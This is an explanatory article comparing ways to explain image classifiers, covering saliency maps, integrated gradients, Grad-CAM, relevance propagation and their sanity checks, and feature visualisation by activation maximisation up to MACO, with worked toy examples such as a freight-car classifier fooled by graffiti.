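# Explaining image classifiers by searching for inputs: a comparison with saliency maps and feature visualisation

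## What each method asks of a classifier, and what it returns

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "freight car" or "gazelle". The network learns its rules from labelled examples, and no engineer writes them down. Explanation methods try to recover some of those rules. A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered to a decision. Other methods search for a new picture, either a photograph altered until the label changes or an image that makes some part of the network respond as strongly as possible.

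### Classifiers, units and gradients

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels on each side has about 150,000 of them. The classifier maps this list to one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The network computes many intermediate numbers, layer by layer, between the pixels and the scores. A *unit* is any of these quantities that somebody wants to explain: a neuron; a channel, which applies one detector at every position in the picture; a learned direction that combines several neurons; or a class score. Every unit returns a number that depends on the picture, so a method that works for a class score usually works for a neuron too.

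These methods rely heavily on the gradient of a unit with respect to the input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a single pixel. Raising one of the pixel's colour values from 232 to 233 lowers the score for "cat" from 96.5 to 96.4 per cent, and the gradient lists that rate of change for every number in the picture. Measuring the rates one at a time would take about 150,000 runs of the network, but backpropagation computes them all in one backward pass. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, which stay fixed here while the picture varies.

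*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presents two methods that use the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. The first produces a saliency map by displaying the size of the gradient at each pixel of a photograph. The second follows the gradient to alter an image step by step so that the class score rises. This produces a picture of the class as the network has learned it, which isn't tied to any particular photograph.

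Following the gradient can, however, produce an *adversarial change*, which alters the network's output but is too slight or too meaningless for people to notice or interpret. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could make a second network with different training data misclassify it too. Although the network responds to such a change, a person looking for an explanation learns nothing from seeing it.

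A *spurious feature* is something that appears alongside a class in the training data without being part of it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner and wolves by the snow behind them. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) cites graffiti on freight cars in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy figures tend not to reveal that a classifier relies on spurious features, because the test pictures often contain the same coincidences as the training pictures.

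A *diffusion model* is an image generator that turns random noise into an image by removing noise step by step. For training, engineers blend a real picture x₀ with random noise ε to get √a·x₀ + √(1−a)·ε, where a ranges from 1 (the clean picture) down towards 0 (pure noise), and train a network to predict ε from the blend. To generate a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts some of the predicted noise. Many diffusion models also take a text prompt, including Stable Diffusion, which Augustin and colleagues use. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture to reduce computation. The generated images look like photographs, so a search that uses a classifier's gradient to steer the generator stays among natural-looking images. A generator used this way is called a *generative prior*.

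### Four questions

| Question | Method | What the answer covers | Data | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which pixels mattered here? | Saliency map | One image | That image | None |
| What does this unit respond to most? | Classic feature visualisation | One unit, whatever the image | None, or almost none | None |
| What would have to change for another decision? | Counterfactual image | One image | That image and a target class | In practice, an image generator |
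| Which realistic images excite this unit, or divide these two models? | Search through a trained image generator | One unit, or a pair of classifiers | Whatever trained the generator | An image generator, plus a second classifier if the aim is disagreement |

Delzer and Bender call methods that explain a single decision local, and those that describe the model's general behaviour global. The term "global" overstates what a picture of one unit explains. Inception V1, an ImageNet network of the 2010s, has over 5,000 channels in nine of its layers, according to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, and a picture of one channel doesn't explain the others.

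Classic feature visualisation searches over the image itself and keeps it legible with hand-made regularisers, which are penalties or small random shifts that discourage noise. It can run without any photographs, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, use a little data by measuring how colours correlate in the training set. Augustin and colleagues use more data to visualise a neuron. They take the training images that activate it most, have a vision-language model list the objects in them, and start the search from a generated picture of one of those objects.

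*Learned Features* gives the standard reason for searching for inputs instead of looking through the training images that activate a unit most. If those images all show a dog with a tennis ball, nobody can tell from them whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or both. A search can, in principle, produce an image of the ball without the dog.

Counterfactual images have the most exact definition of the four. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, set three conditions: the decision really changes (validity), the new image stays close to the original (proximity), and it still looks real (plausibility). The first two translate directly into a quantity to minimise,

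λ · L(f(x′), y′) + D(x′, x),

where x is the original image, x′ the candidate, y′ the class to reach, L the gap between the classifier's output and that class, D a distance between images, and λ the weight on changing the decision. Nothing in the formula secures plausibility, and an adversarial change can satisfy everything that is in it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, an early paper on explaining automated decisions this way, already gave a section to the relation between the two. Hence the second model in the table: the generator supplies the condition that the formula lacks.

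### A classifier with three inputs

Suppose a classifier receives three numbers in place of pixels, each from 0 to 1: car body b, graffiti g and sky s. Its score for "freight car" is

f = b + 3g − 2,

and it gives that label when the score is above zero. The picture to explain shows a whole car covered in graffiti, b = 1 and g = 1, under some sky or other. It scores 2. Anyone who can read the formula sees the fault at once. A clean freight car (b = 1, g = 0) scores −1 and goes unrecognised, while a graffitied wall with no car at all (b = 0, g = 1) scores 1 and passes for a freight car. The methods have to bring this out for someone who cannot read the formula.

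**Saliency map.** The gradient is (1, 3, 0) for body, graffiti and sky. A common way to assign credit multiplies each entry by the input's value, which here gives (1, 3, 0) again, so graffiti gets three quarters of the credit and the sky none. Because the score is linear, each product is also the amount the score would fall if that feature were removed, so removing all the graffiti would lower it by exactly 3. For the clean car, the gradient is the same but gradient times input is (1, 0, 0), so graffiti gets no credit even though its absence is what lowered the score. Mucsányi and colleagues point out the same effect in photographs, where a black pixel has the value zero and so never gets credit. They distinguish the product, which measures what an input contributed, from the gradient alone, which measures what a small change to the input would do.

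**Classic feature visualisation.** The score is highest at b = 1 and g = 1, whatever the value of s. The search therefore correctly returns a car with graffiti, but body and graffiti both appear at full strength, so the picture doesn't show that one counts three times as much as the other. Something other than the score has to determine s. Simonyan and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared inputs. In this example, a small penalty of that kind would set s to 0, because sky adds to the penalty without raising the score.

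**Counterfactual image.** The decision changes where b + 3g falls to 2. The nearest such point in Euclidean (straight-line) distance is b = 0.8, g = 0.4, and the label changes just past it. To change as few inputs as possible, one can leave the car as it is and lower g to 1/3. Fading only the car never works, because the score is still 1 with no car left. The two changes that work are almost the same size, 0.63 and 0.67, but they give slightly different explanations, and only the choice of distance decides between them. Changing only the graffiti is arguably more plausible, because real photographs do not contain a car body that is four fifths present. Either way, the graffiti changes most, and a viewer would probably see that the label depends mainly on it.

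**Realistic images found by search.** With a generative prior, searching for a high score again produces car and graffiti, but the sky now comes from the generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the distribution of images that stays closest to natural images while exciting a unit to a required average level. The formula multiplies the natural probability of each image by exp(β · f), where β sets the strength of the pull, and rescales. Since the freight-car score does not contain s, that factor is the same for every sky. The sky in the result therefore varies just as it does in natural pictures with that much car and graffiti. If freight cars mostly stand under bright skies, the search will mostly return bright skies because of the generator, not the classifier.

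Augustin and colleagues compare two classifiers by searching for images where one is confident of a class and the other is not. Suppose the second classifier is h = 3b + g − 2, which swaps the weights of f. Both classifiers give the original picture a score of 2, so it does not distinguish them. The difference f − h is 2g − 2b, which is largest at b = 0, g = 1. That is an image with graffiti and no car, which f accepts with a score of 1 and h rejects with a score of −1. This image shows the fault in f more plainly than any other answer in the example, but finding it requires a second classifier without that fault, and the sky still depends on the generator.

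### What three inputs hide

Three inputs are too few for adversarial changes. If D measures the largest change to any single input, the smallest change that lowers the score by 2 takes 0.5 off both body and graffiti, which anyone would notice. But if the score is a linear function of 150,000 inputs whose weights average 0.01 in size, changing each input by about 0.0013 can lower it by the same amount. That is a third of the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can store. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general argument that shifting each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight moves the score by ε times n times the average size of the weights, however small ε is.

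"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports a test of the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, though the digits stayed readable. The pattern of shifts had no recognisable connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7. So the most efficient change can be useless as an explanation, even for a linear model, whose every weight can be inspected.

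Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, have the same weakness before any training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that with random weights, a fixed number of layers and some mild further conditions, a single gradient step on the image is usually enough to change the network's decision. The size of the step relative to the image shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs. This does not settle how a trained network behaves, but it suggests that the number of inputs contributes to the weakness at least as much as anything the network learned.

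In the example, each feature is also a separate input. In a photograph of a car with graffiti, the same pixels show both the body and the paint, so a heat map that highlights the side panel cannot distinguish a classifier that relies on the panel from one that relies on the paint. Zhou and colleagues see this as a basic difference between vision and language models, because text comes in discrete tokens, whereas the meanings in an image are entangled and not tied to separate units.

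Finally, real scores are not linear. Suppose the formula were f = b + 3bg − 2, so that graffiti counts only when there is a car under it. The original picture still scores 2 and a clean car still scores −1. But the gradient at the original picture is now (4, 3, 0), which ranks the car body above the graffiti, and the credits add up to 7 although the score is only 4 higher than for an empty picture. The graffitied wall, which the first formula accepted, now scores −2. A gradient is accurate only near the picture where it was computed, and in a deep network it can change from one photograph to the next.

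## Saliency maps: assigning a decision to pixels

Saliency maps can take little computation, since a gradient map needs only one backward pass through the network. They don't use an image generator, so nothing in the result can come from a generator's training data. The map concerns the actual photograph and decision in question rather than a generated image. Some methods also come with proofs that they divide credit for the decision among the pixels according to stated rules.

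Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* why they wanted such rules. When a map looks wrong, the method may have misrepresented the network, or the network may rely on the wrong thing, and they could think of no experiment that reliably separated the two. For example, deleting the highlighted pixels produces an unnatural picture, and the score may drop only because the training data contained nothing like it. So they listed properties that any fair division of credit should have and looked for a method that has them.

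### Integrated gradients

The plain gradient map gives pixel i the value ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the class score. It fails a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity: if a picture differs from a reference picture in only one feature and gets a different score, that feature must receive some credit. Their counterexample is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. Moving from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets no credit.

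Integrated gradients, their own method, collects the gradient along the way. It needs a *baseline* x̄, a reference input that stands for the absence of evidence, which for photographs is usually an all-black image. The method fades the photograph in from the baseline, averages the gradient over the whole transition, and multiplies the average by the distance each pixel has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

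The credits then add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property known as completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, usually to within 5 per cent. The developer can check the approximation by comparing the total credit with the difference between the two scores.

Integrated gradients corrects the overcounting in the freight-car score with an interaction, f = b + 3bg − 2. Gradient times input gave the graffitied car credits totalling 7, although its score is only 4 higher than the empty picture's. With the empty picture as baseline, integrated gradients averages the gradient over the points b = g = α, for α from 0 to 1. The gradient at each point is 1 + 3α for the car body and 3α for the graffiti, so the averages are 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 4. The body gets its own contribution of 1, and the two features split their joint effect of 3 equally.

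The result depends heavily on the baseline, however:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Credit to car body | Credit to graffiti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty picture (b = 0, g = 0) | −2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Clean car (b = 1, g = 0) | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Graffitied wall (b = 0, g = 1) | −2 | 4 | 0 |

Every row satisfies completeness, but each shows something different. Comparison with a clean car shows what the graffiti added, while comparison with a wall shows what the car added. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content. They also warn that a picture full of content can score near zero after an adversarial change, which would make it a bad baseline.

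The path from baseline to photograph is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they accepted averaging over several paths as a reasonable alternative. For the function min(x₁, x₂), going from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while averaging over the two orders of raising the inputs gives each a half. They thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply new sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with a different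 path, which preserves completeness but may sacrifice the equal treatment of interchangeable inputs.

### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM assigns credit at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Each channel k of that layer is a small grid of responses, Aᵏ. The method averages the gradient of the class score over the grid's Z positions, which gives one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

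αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).

A program then stretches the result over the photograph. In ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, the grid has 7 by 7 cells for a picture 224 pixels wide, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth blobs are easier to read than a grainy gradient map, but they can't show anything finer than the grid.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score itself and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. In its simplest form, the relevance R of neuron i is

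Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ,

where a is a neuron's activation, w the weight of a connection, and j runs over the neurons of the next layer. If a neuron has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, the inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5. Apart from what constant terms in the network absorb, the total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score.

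Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can assign credit differently in two networks that compute exactly the same function by different internal steps. This is a fault if the explanation should describe the function, but less clearly a fault if it should describe the particular network. Their objection to guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, is harder to answer. Take f = max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) for non-negative inputs. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and integrated gradients from (0, 0) assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. For a network that computes this function, guided backpropagation gives x₂ no credit at any input, although raising x₂ lowers the output.

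### From many maps to a statement about the classifier

A saliency map covers one picture, and nobody can inspect thousands of maps carefully. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) therefore sort them automatically with spectral relevance analysis. This method computes a relevance map for every picture of a class and groups similar maps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities. Large gaps between the eigenvalues suggest that the classifier has several distinct ways of reaching the same label. A person then looks at a few maps from each group.

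They applied it to the horse pictures of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and to a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older design that is not a neural network. The maps fell into four groups. One group marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two marked a source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The tag, a copyright notice, appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting it out weakened the "horse" decision significantly, and pasting it into a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network trained on the same pictures.

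Clustering wasn't essential for this discovery. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL competition had overlooked the tags for years, but a map of a single test image can reveal such a cue. The better evidence for clustering comes from the neural network. Its aeroplane maps fell into clearly separate groups, one of which marked the padding, mostly plain blue for aeroplanes, that a program had added at the borders to make the pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

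In both cases the researchers used the maps to choose an edit, and the edited picture confirmed their suspicion. Delzer and Bender used the sorting in 2026 to find groups of training pictures with and without a spurious feature, and they report that it works poorly when the features are complex or one group is very small.

### Where, not what

A heat map works very well for a copyright tag, which is small, sits in a corner and shares its pixels with no other cue. Other cues overlap, as graffiti does with the panel under it. Consider a row of four pixels and two classifiers. The colour classifier's score is the average of the pixels, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4. The stripe classifier's score is (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/4, which is high when bright and dark pixels alternate. The gradients are (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and (¼, −¼, ¼, −¼). A heat map that displays the size of the gradient is identical for both, though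 one classifier responds to brightness and the other to texture. A map that keeps the signs differs between the two, but the viewer would have to recognise a stripe detector from a pattern of pluses and minuses. Grad-CAM loses even that pattern, because it merges the whole row into one cell.

So a map says where the evidence lies and leaves the viewer to guess whether it is colour, texture or shape.

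A saliency map cannot usefully locate cues such as blur and colour tints, which cover the whole picture. Delzer and Bender list colour casts and background textures, along with watermarks, among the shortcuts that networks often take. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) measures the problem indirectly in a network that identifies tree species by the colour and texture of their bark. The study deleted the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and tracked how quickly the network's confidence fell, then did the same with a random ranking. Over 200 images, the area under the curve was 0.298 for Grad-CAM and 0.342 for the random ranking, where lower is better. The paper attributes the modest gap to evidence that spreads across the trunk.

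Absent objects are even harder to handle. With an empty baseline, integrated gradients assigns zero to the clean freight car's missing graffiti, just as gradient times input does. With the graffitied car as the baseline, graffiti gets the correct score of −3, but anyone who chooses that baseline must already suspect that graffiti matters.

### Maps of networks with random weights

A map can also look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks. After each stage they computed the maps again and compared them with the originals. They repeated the test on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. In a second experiment they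 shuffled the training labels to remove any link between picture and label, then trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because the maps stayed nearly the same however much of the network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a classifier.

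Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, and its inventors had already disputed it. The dispute began with a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply by two of the inventors, attributed the apparent insensitivity to how the workshop paper compared the maps. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels get zero credit from any network, so two maps agree on them automatically. The workshop paper had also dropped the signs of the credits. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the rank correlation between the maps of the trained and the random network fell to zero.

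"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports both signed and unsigned comparisons, and its signed correlation also vanishes almost as soon as the top layers are randomised. This answers the numerical criticism of integrated gradients, but the visual criticism remains because the formula multiplies by the input image, which keeps the outline of a bird visible in the map of a partly randomised network. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that the display needed more work.

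Defenders of the methods that failed have questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task: guided backpropagation also passes when the pictures contain several objects and only one determines the label. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several inventors of relevance propagation, compared the test with another measure in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with blurred copies and measured how the score changed. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

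They give two reasons for the conflict. First, a map of pure noise changes completely whenever one recomputes it, so noisy methods score well. Second, randomising the weights near the output leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. In ResNet-34, many signals bypass the randomised layer through skip connections, and the class scores before and after randomisation remain correlated. A faithful map, one that reflects what the network responds to, should then stay partly the same.

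Binder and colleagues accept the test as a pass-or-fail check but not as a way to rank methods, which seems right. Their evidence for guided backpropagation is weaker than it looks, because any map that finds the main object would do well on the blurring test whenever the network relies on that object.

### What a high credit implies

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) criticises the axioms. Its theorem covers every method that is complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's credit is what it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients is complete and linear, and so is SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over combinations of the other features.

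The user wants to know how the score would behave if one feature of the picture changed by up to δ, and has two hypotheses, for example "it rises" and "it falls". The theorem assumes that the baseline reaches outside this range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to continue in any piecewise linear way beyond it, which holds for neural networks of moderate size. Then any rule for choosing between the hypotheses from the credits satisfies

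specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

where the two terms are the worst-case rates of correct answers when the first or the second hypothesis is true. Tossing a coin achieves 1.

One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the input x = 1, and compare three functions:

- f(x) = x, which is still rising at the input;
- a function that climbs to 2 at x = ½ and has come down to 1 at the input, where it is still falling;
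- a function that climbs to 1 at x = ½ and is flat from there on.

All of them go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness must give each a credit of 1. The plain gradient distinguishes them, with values of 1, −2 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always do this for sufficiently small changes, which is awkward for methods designed to improve on it.

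A worst-case theorem might not matter for the networks people train in practice, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three image collections, changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range, and tested whether the credits predicted the direction or strength of the network's response. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient and two other local methods all performed near chance, although the gradient and the other two local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data. The networks were small, and people don't read heat maps one pixel at a time. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiments tested only single pixels.

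The best reply to the theorem was written before it, in 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that relevance propagation explains the output itself and not how it changes for nearby inputs. On this view, a pixel's credit is its share of a score the network has already given, and implies nothing about other pictures. The reply is consistent, but it greatly limits what credits can show, because whether a classifier relies on a copyright tag depends on what it does without the tag. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing this directly by running the network on many altered inputs. For ten pixels and a network whose output changes only gradually, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

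*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post in the Mindful Modeler newsletter, offers a more pragmatic defence. It accepts that many criticisms of attribution can guide research, but rejects "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method before its target has a perfect definition.

### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes saliency maps as among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers, but also as noisy, unstable and easy to manipulate. The paper changes how the network is trained rather than the saliency method. Training on adversarial examples made the maps sparser and more stable under image noise, but could make them less stable in another respect. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training largely fixed this instability.

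Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them, including the baseline and the path. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct, because choosing between methods means choosing between axioms.

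The theoretical case for saliency maps has weakened since Bilodeau and colleagues' work. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank interchangeable features in opposite orders, so a full ranking that is faithful to one model can't also be stable across all of them. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated in almost any photograph, which suggests that retraining a classifier could change how its heat maps rank pixels even if the classifier gets no better or worse.

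There is also no known correct map to check a saliency map against. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, notes that the results of deletion tests depend on the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them and which class's score is tracked. Comparing the map with an outline of the object is not a reliable alternative. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) observes that if a classifier relies on the background, a faithful map will miss the object and score poorly in such a comparison.

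## Classic feature visualisation: synthesising the input a unit responds to most

The four-pixel colour and stripe classifiers have identical heat maps of gradient sizes, but different inputs maximise their scores. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the colour score, which is the average of the four pixels, is highest for (1, 1, 1, 1), a plain bright row. The stripe score, (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/4, is highest for (1, 0, 1, 0), a striped row. Researchers call the search for such inputs *activation maximisation*, and classic feature visualisation applies it to the image itself.

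Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the idea in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* to compare what different deep networks had learned, which accuracy figures didn't show. According to the survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), they tried it on two early kinds of deep network trained on handwritten digits. They fixed the length of the input (the square root of the sum of its squared values) at 1 because, as *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) explains, the input could otherwise grow for ever.

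Simple algebra gives the input of length 1 that a first-layer unit responds to most, which is the unit's own list of weights, rescaled. For the stripe classifier, this is (½, −½, ½, −½). A unit in a higher layer depends on the pixels through several non-linear steps, so a formula is hard to find and a program has to search for the input.

### Causes and companions

The obvious alternative to synthesising an image is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the unit most. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), following Erhan and colleagues, calls this a needless restriction, since the same question makes sense for any possible image.

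*Feature Visualization* makes the stronger case for search by arguing that it separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it in photographs, as the dog with the tennis ball illustrated. Search is also more flexible, since a researcher can look for an image that excites two neurons at once, or repeat the search during training to watch a feature develop.

Photographs also have advantages, according to the same article. They are varied and include inputs that activate the unit only moderately, whereas a search usually returns one extreme example.

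### The search step by step

The researcher first chooses what to maximise, which can be one neuron at one position, a whole channel averaged over all positions, or a class. For a class, *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising the raw score rather than the probability that the network computes from it. With only two classes, the probability depends on the difference between their scores. If the scores are 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.73. Raising its score to 3 increases the probability to 0.88, but so does lowering the other score to 0. A search for high probability can therefore work by removing evidence for other classes instead of adding evidence for the chosen one.

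*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) sets out a compact version of the loop. The program fills an image with random values between 0 and 1 and then repeats the following steps 20 times:

- rescale and shift the image slightly at random, and blur it;
- run the network and take the average response of the chosen channel;
- compute the gradient of that response with respect to the pixels, and rescale the gradient to length 1;
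- add 0.1 times the result to the image, and clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

The stripe classifier's gradient is (¼, −¼, ¼, −¼) everywhere. Scaled to length 1, it is (½, −½, ½, −½). If we start from a uniform grey row and leave out the random changes and the blur, each step moves every pixel by 0.05, and after ten steps the row is (1, 0, 1, 0).

### Why the bare search returns noise

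On a real network, the loop without the first step produces an image full of fine, meaningless texture that strongly activates the unit. *Feature Visualization* connects this texture with adversarial changes and reports that carefully tuning the step size doesn't prevent it. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit really detects appears, but the noise dominates.

The article offers only a partial explanation of the noise, attributing an important part of it to the way networks shrink an image as they process it. For example, a layer might slide a three-pixel window along a row of seven pixels, moving two pixels at a time. The window covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each lie in two windows and the others in one. With equal weights, the gradient of the total response is proportional to (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1), whatever the picture shows. Every step of the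 search adds this ripple to the image. In two dimensions the ripple becomes a checkerboard, and several such layers compound it.

Penalising large pixel values doesn't help much. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the results as mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places, and says they score highly for the class but often look unnatural. Researchers therefore developed three remedies that are more specific, and most visualisations from the late 2010s combine at least two.

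**Frequency penalties** discourage fine detail. The program subtracts a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at every step, which has much the same effect. This can also suppress fine detail that the unit detects. For example, if the program subtracts a quarter of the summed squared differences between neighbours from the stripe score, the striped row (1, 0, 1, 0) gets ½ − ¾ = −¼. The best row is then (1, ½, ½, 0), which gets ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛. It fades from bright to dark, so it doesn't show that the unit detects stripes. Some researchers reduce this problem a little by using a filter that smooths flat areas but preserves edges.

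**Random transformations** shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes build up. Shifting the stripes by one pixel turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 1), which scores −½, so the average score over the two positions is zero. Other patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixel grid, including most of the noise, cancel in the same way. A channel would keep its stripes, though, because it applies the same detector at every position. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5 per cent, over 2,560 steps.

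**Fourier parameterisation** uses a Fourier transform to represent an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and the search adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. It also rescales the strengths so that coarse waves, which carry most of the energy in photographs, change more easily. Suppose the program stores the strength of a coarse wave as u = 10a and that of a fine wave as v = b, and adjusts a and b. If equal increases in u and v raise the score equally, the gradient for a is ten times the gradient for b, and each unit added to a adds ten units to u. One step of plain gradient ascent therefore increases u 100 times as much as v.

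This rescaling does not change which image scores highest, only the path the search takes towards it. The path affects the result because these searches stop well short of the highest possible score. *Feature Visualization* reports that results kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, and leaves open whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

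All three remedies make weak assumptions about what pictures look like. The article describes a scale that runs from no regularisation, which gives adversarial noise, to photographs from the training set, which bring back the misleading content that tends to appear alongside what the unit responds to. A trained image generator is close to the photographs on that scale.

### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

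By 2023 the usual method no longer worked on large new networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) visualised all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. They averaged the Fourier spectra of the resulting images and found far more energy in the fine waves than in ImageNet photographs, an excess they hadn't seen with older networks. Their explanation is that in a very deep network the preference for coarse waves no longer suppresses the fine ones, however many random transformations the search includes.

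Their method, MACO, prevents this outright. Each wave has a magnitude r, its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural photographs and searches only over the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}), with r fixed,

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into pixels. This halves the number of quantities to adjust, and the method needs only random crops and a little added noise. Fel and colleagues chose phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase and much less by magnitude.

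Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 64 to 96 per cent of the MACO images made for one transformer, compared with 25 to 61 per cent of those made with the older Fourier method. People who saw MACO images also predicted the networks' responses better than people who saw Fourier images.

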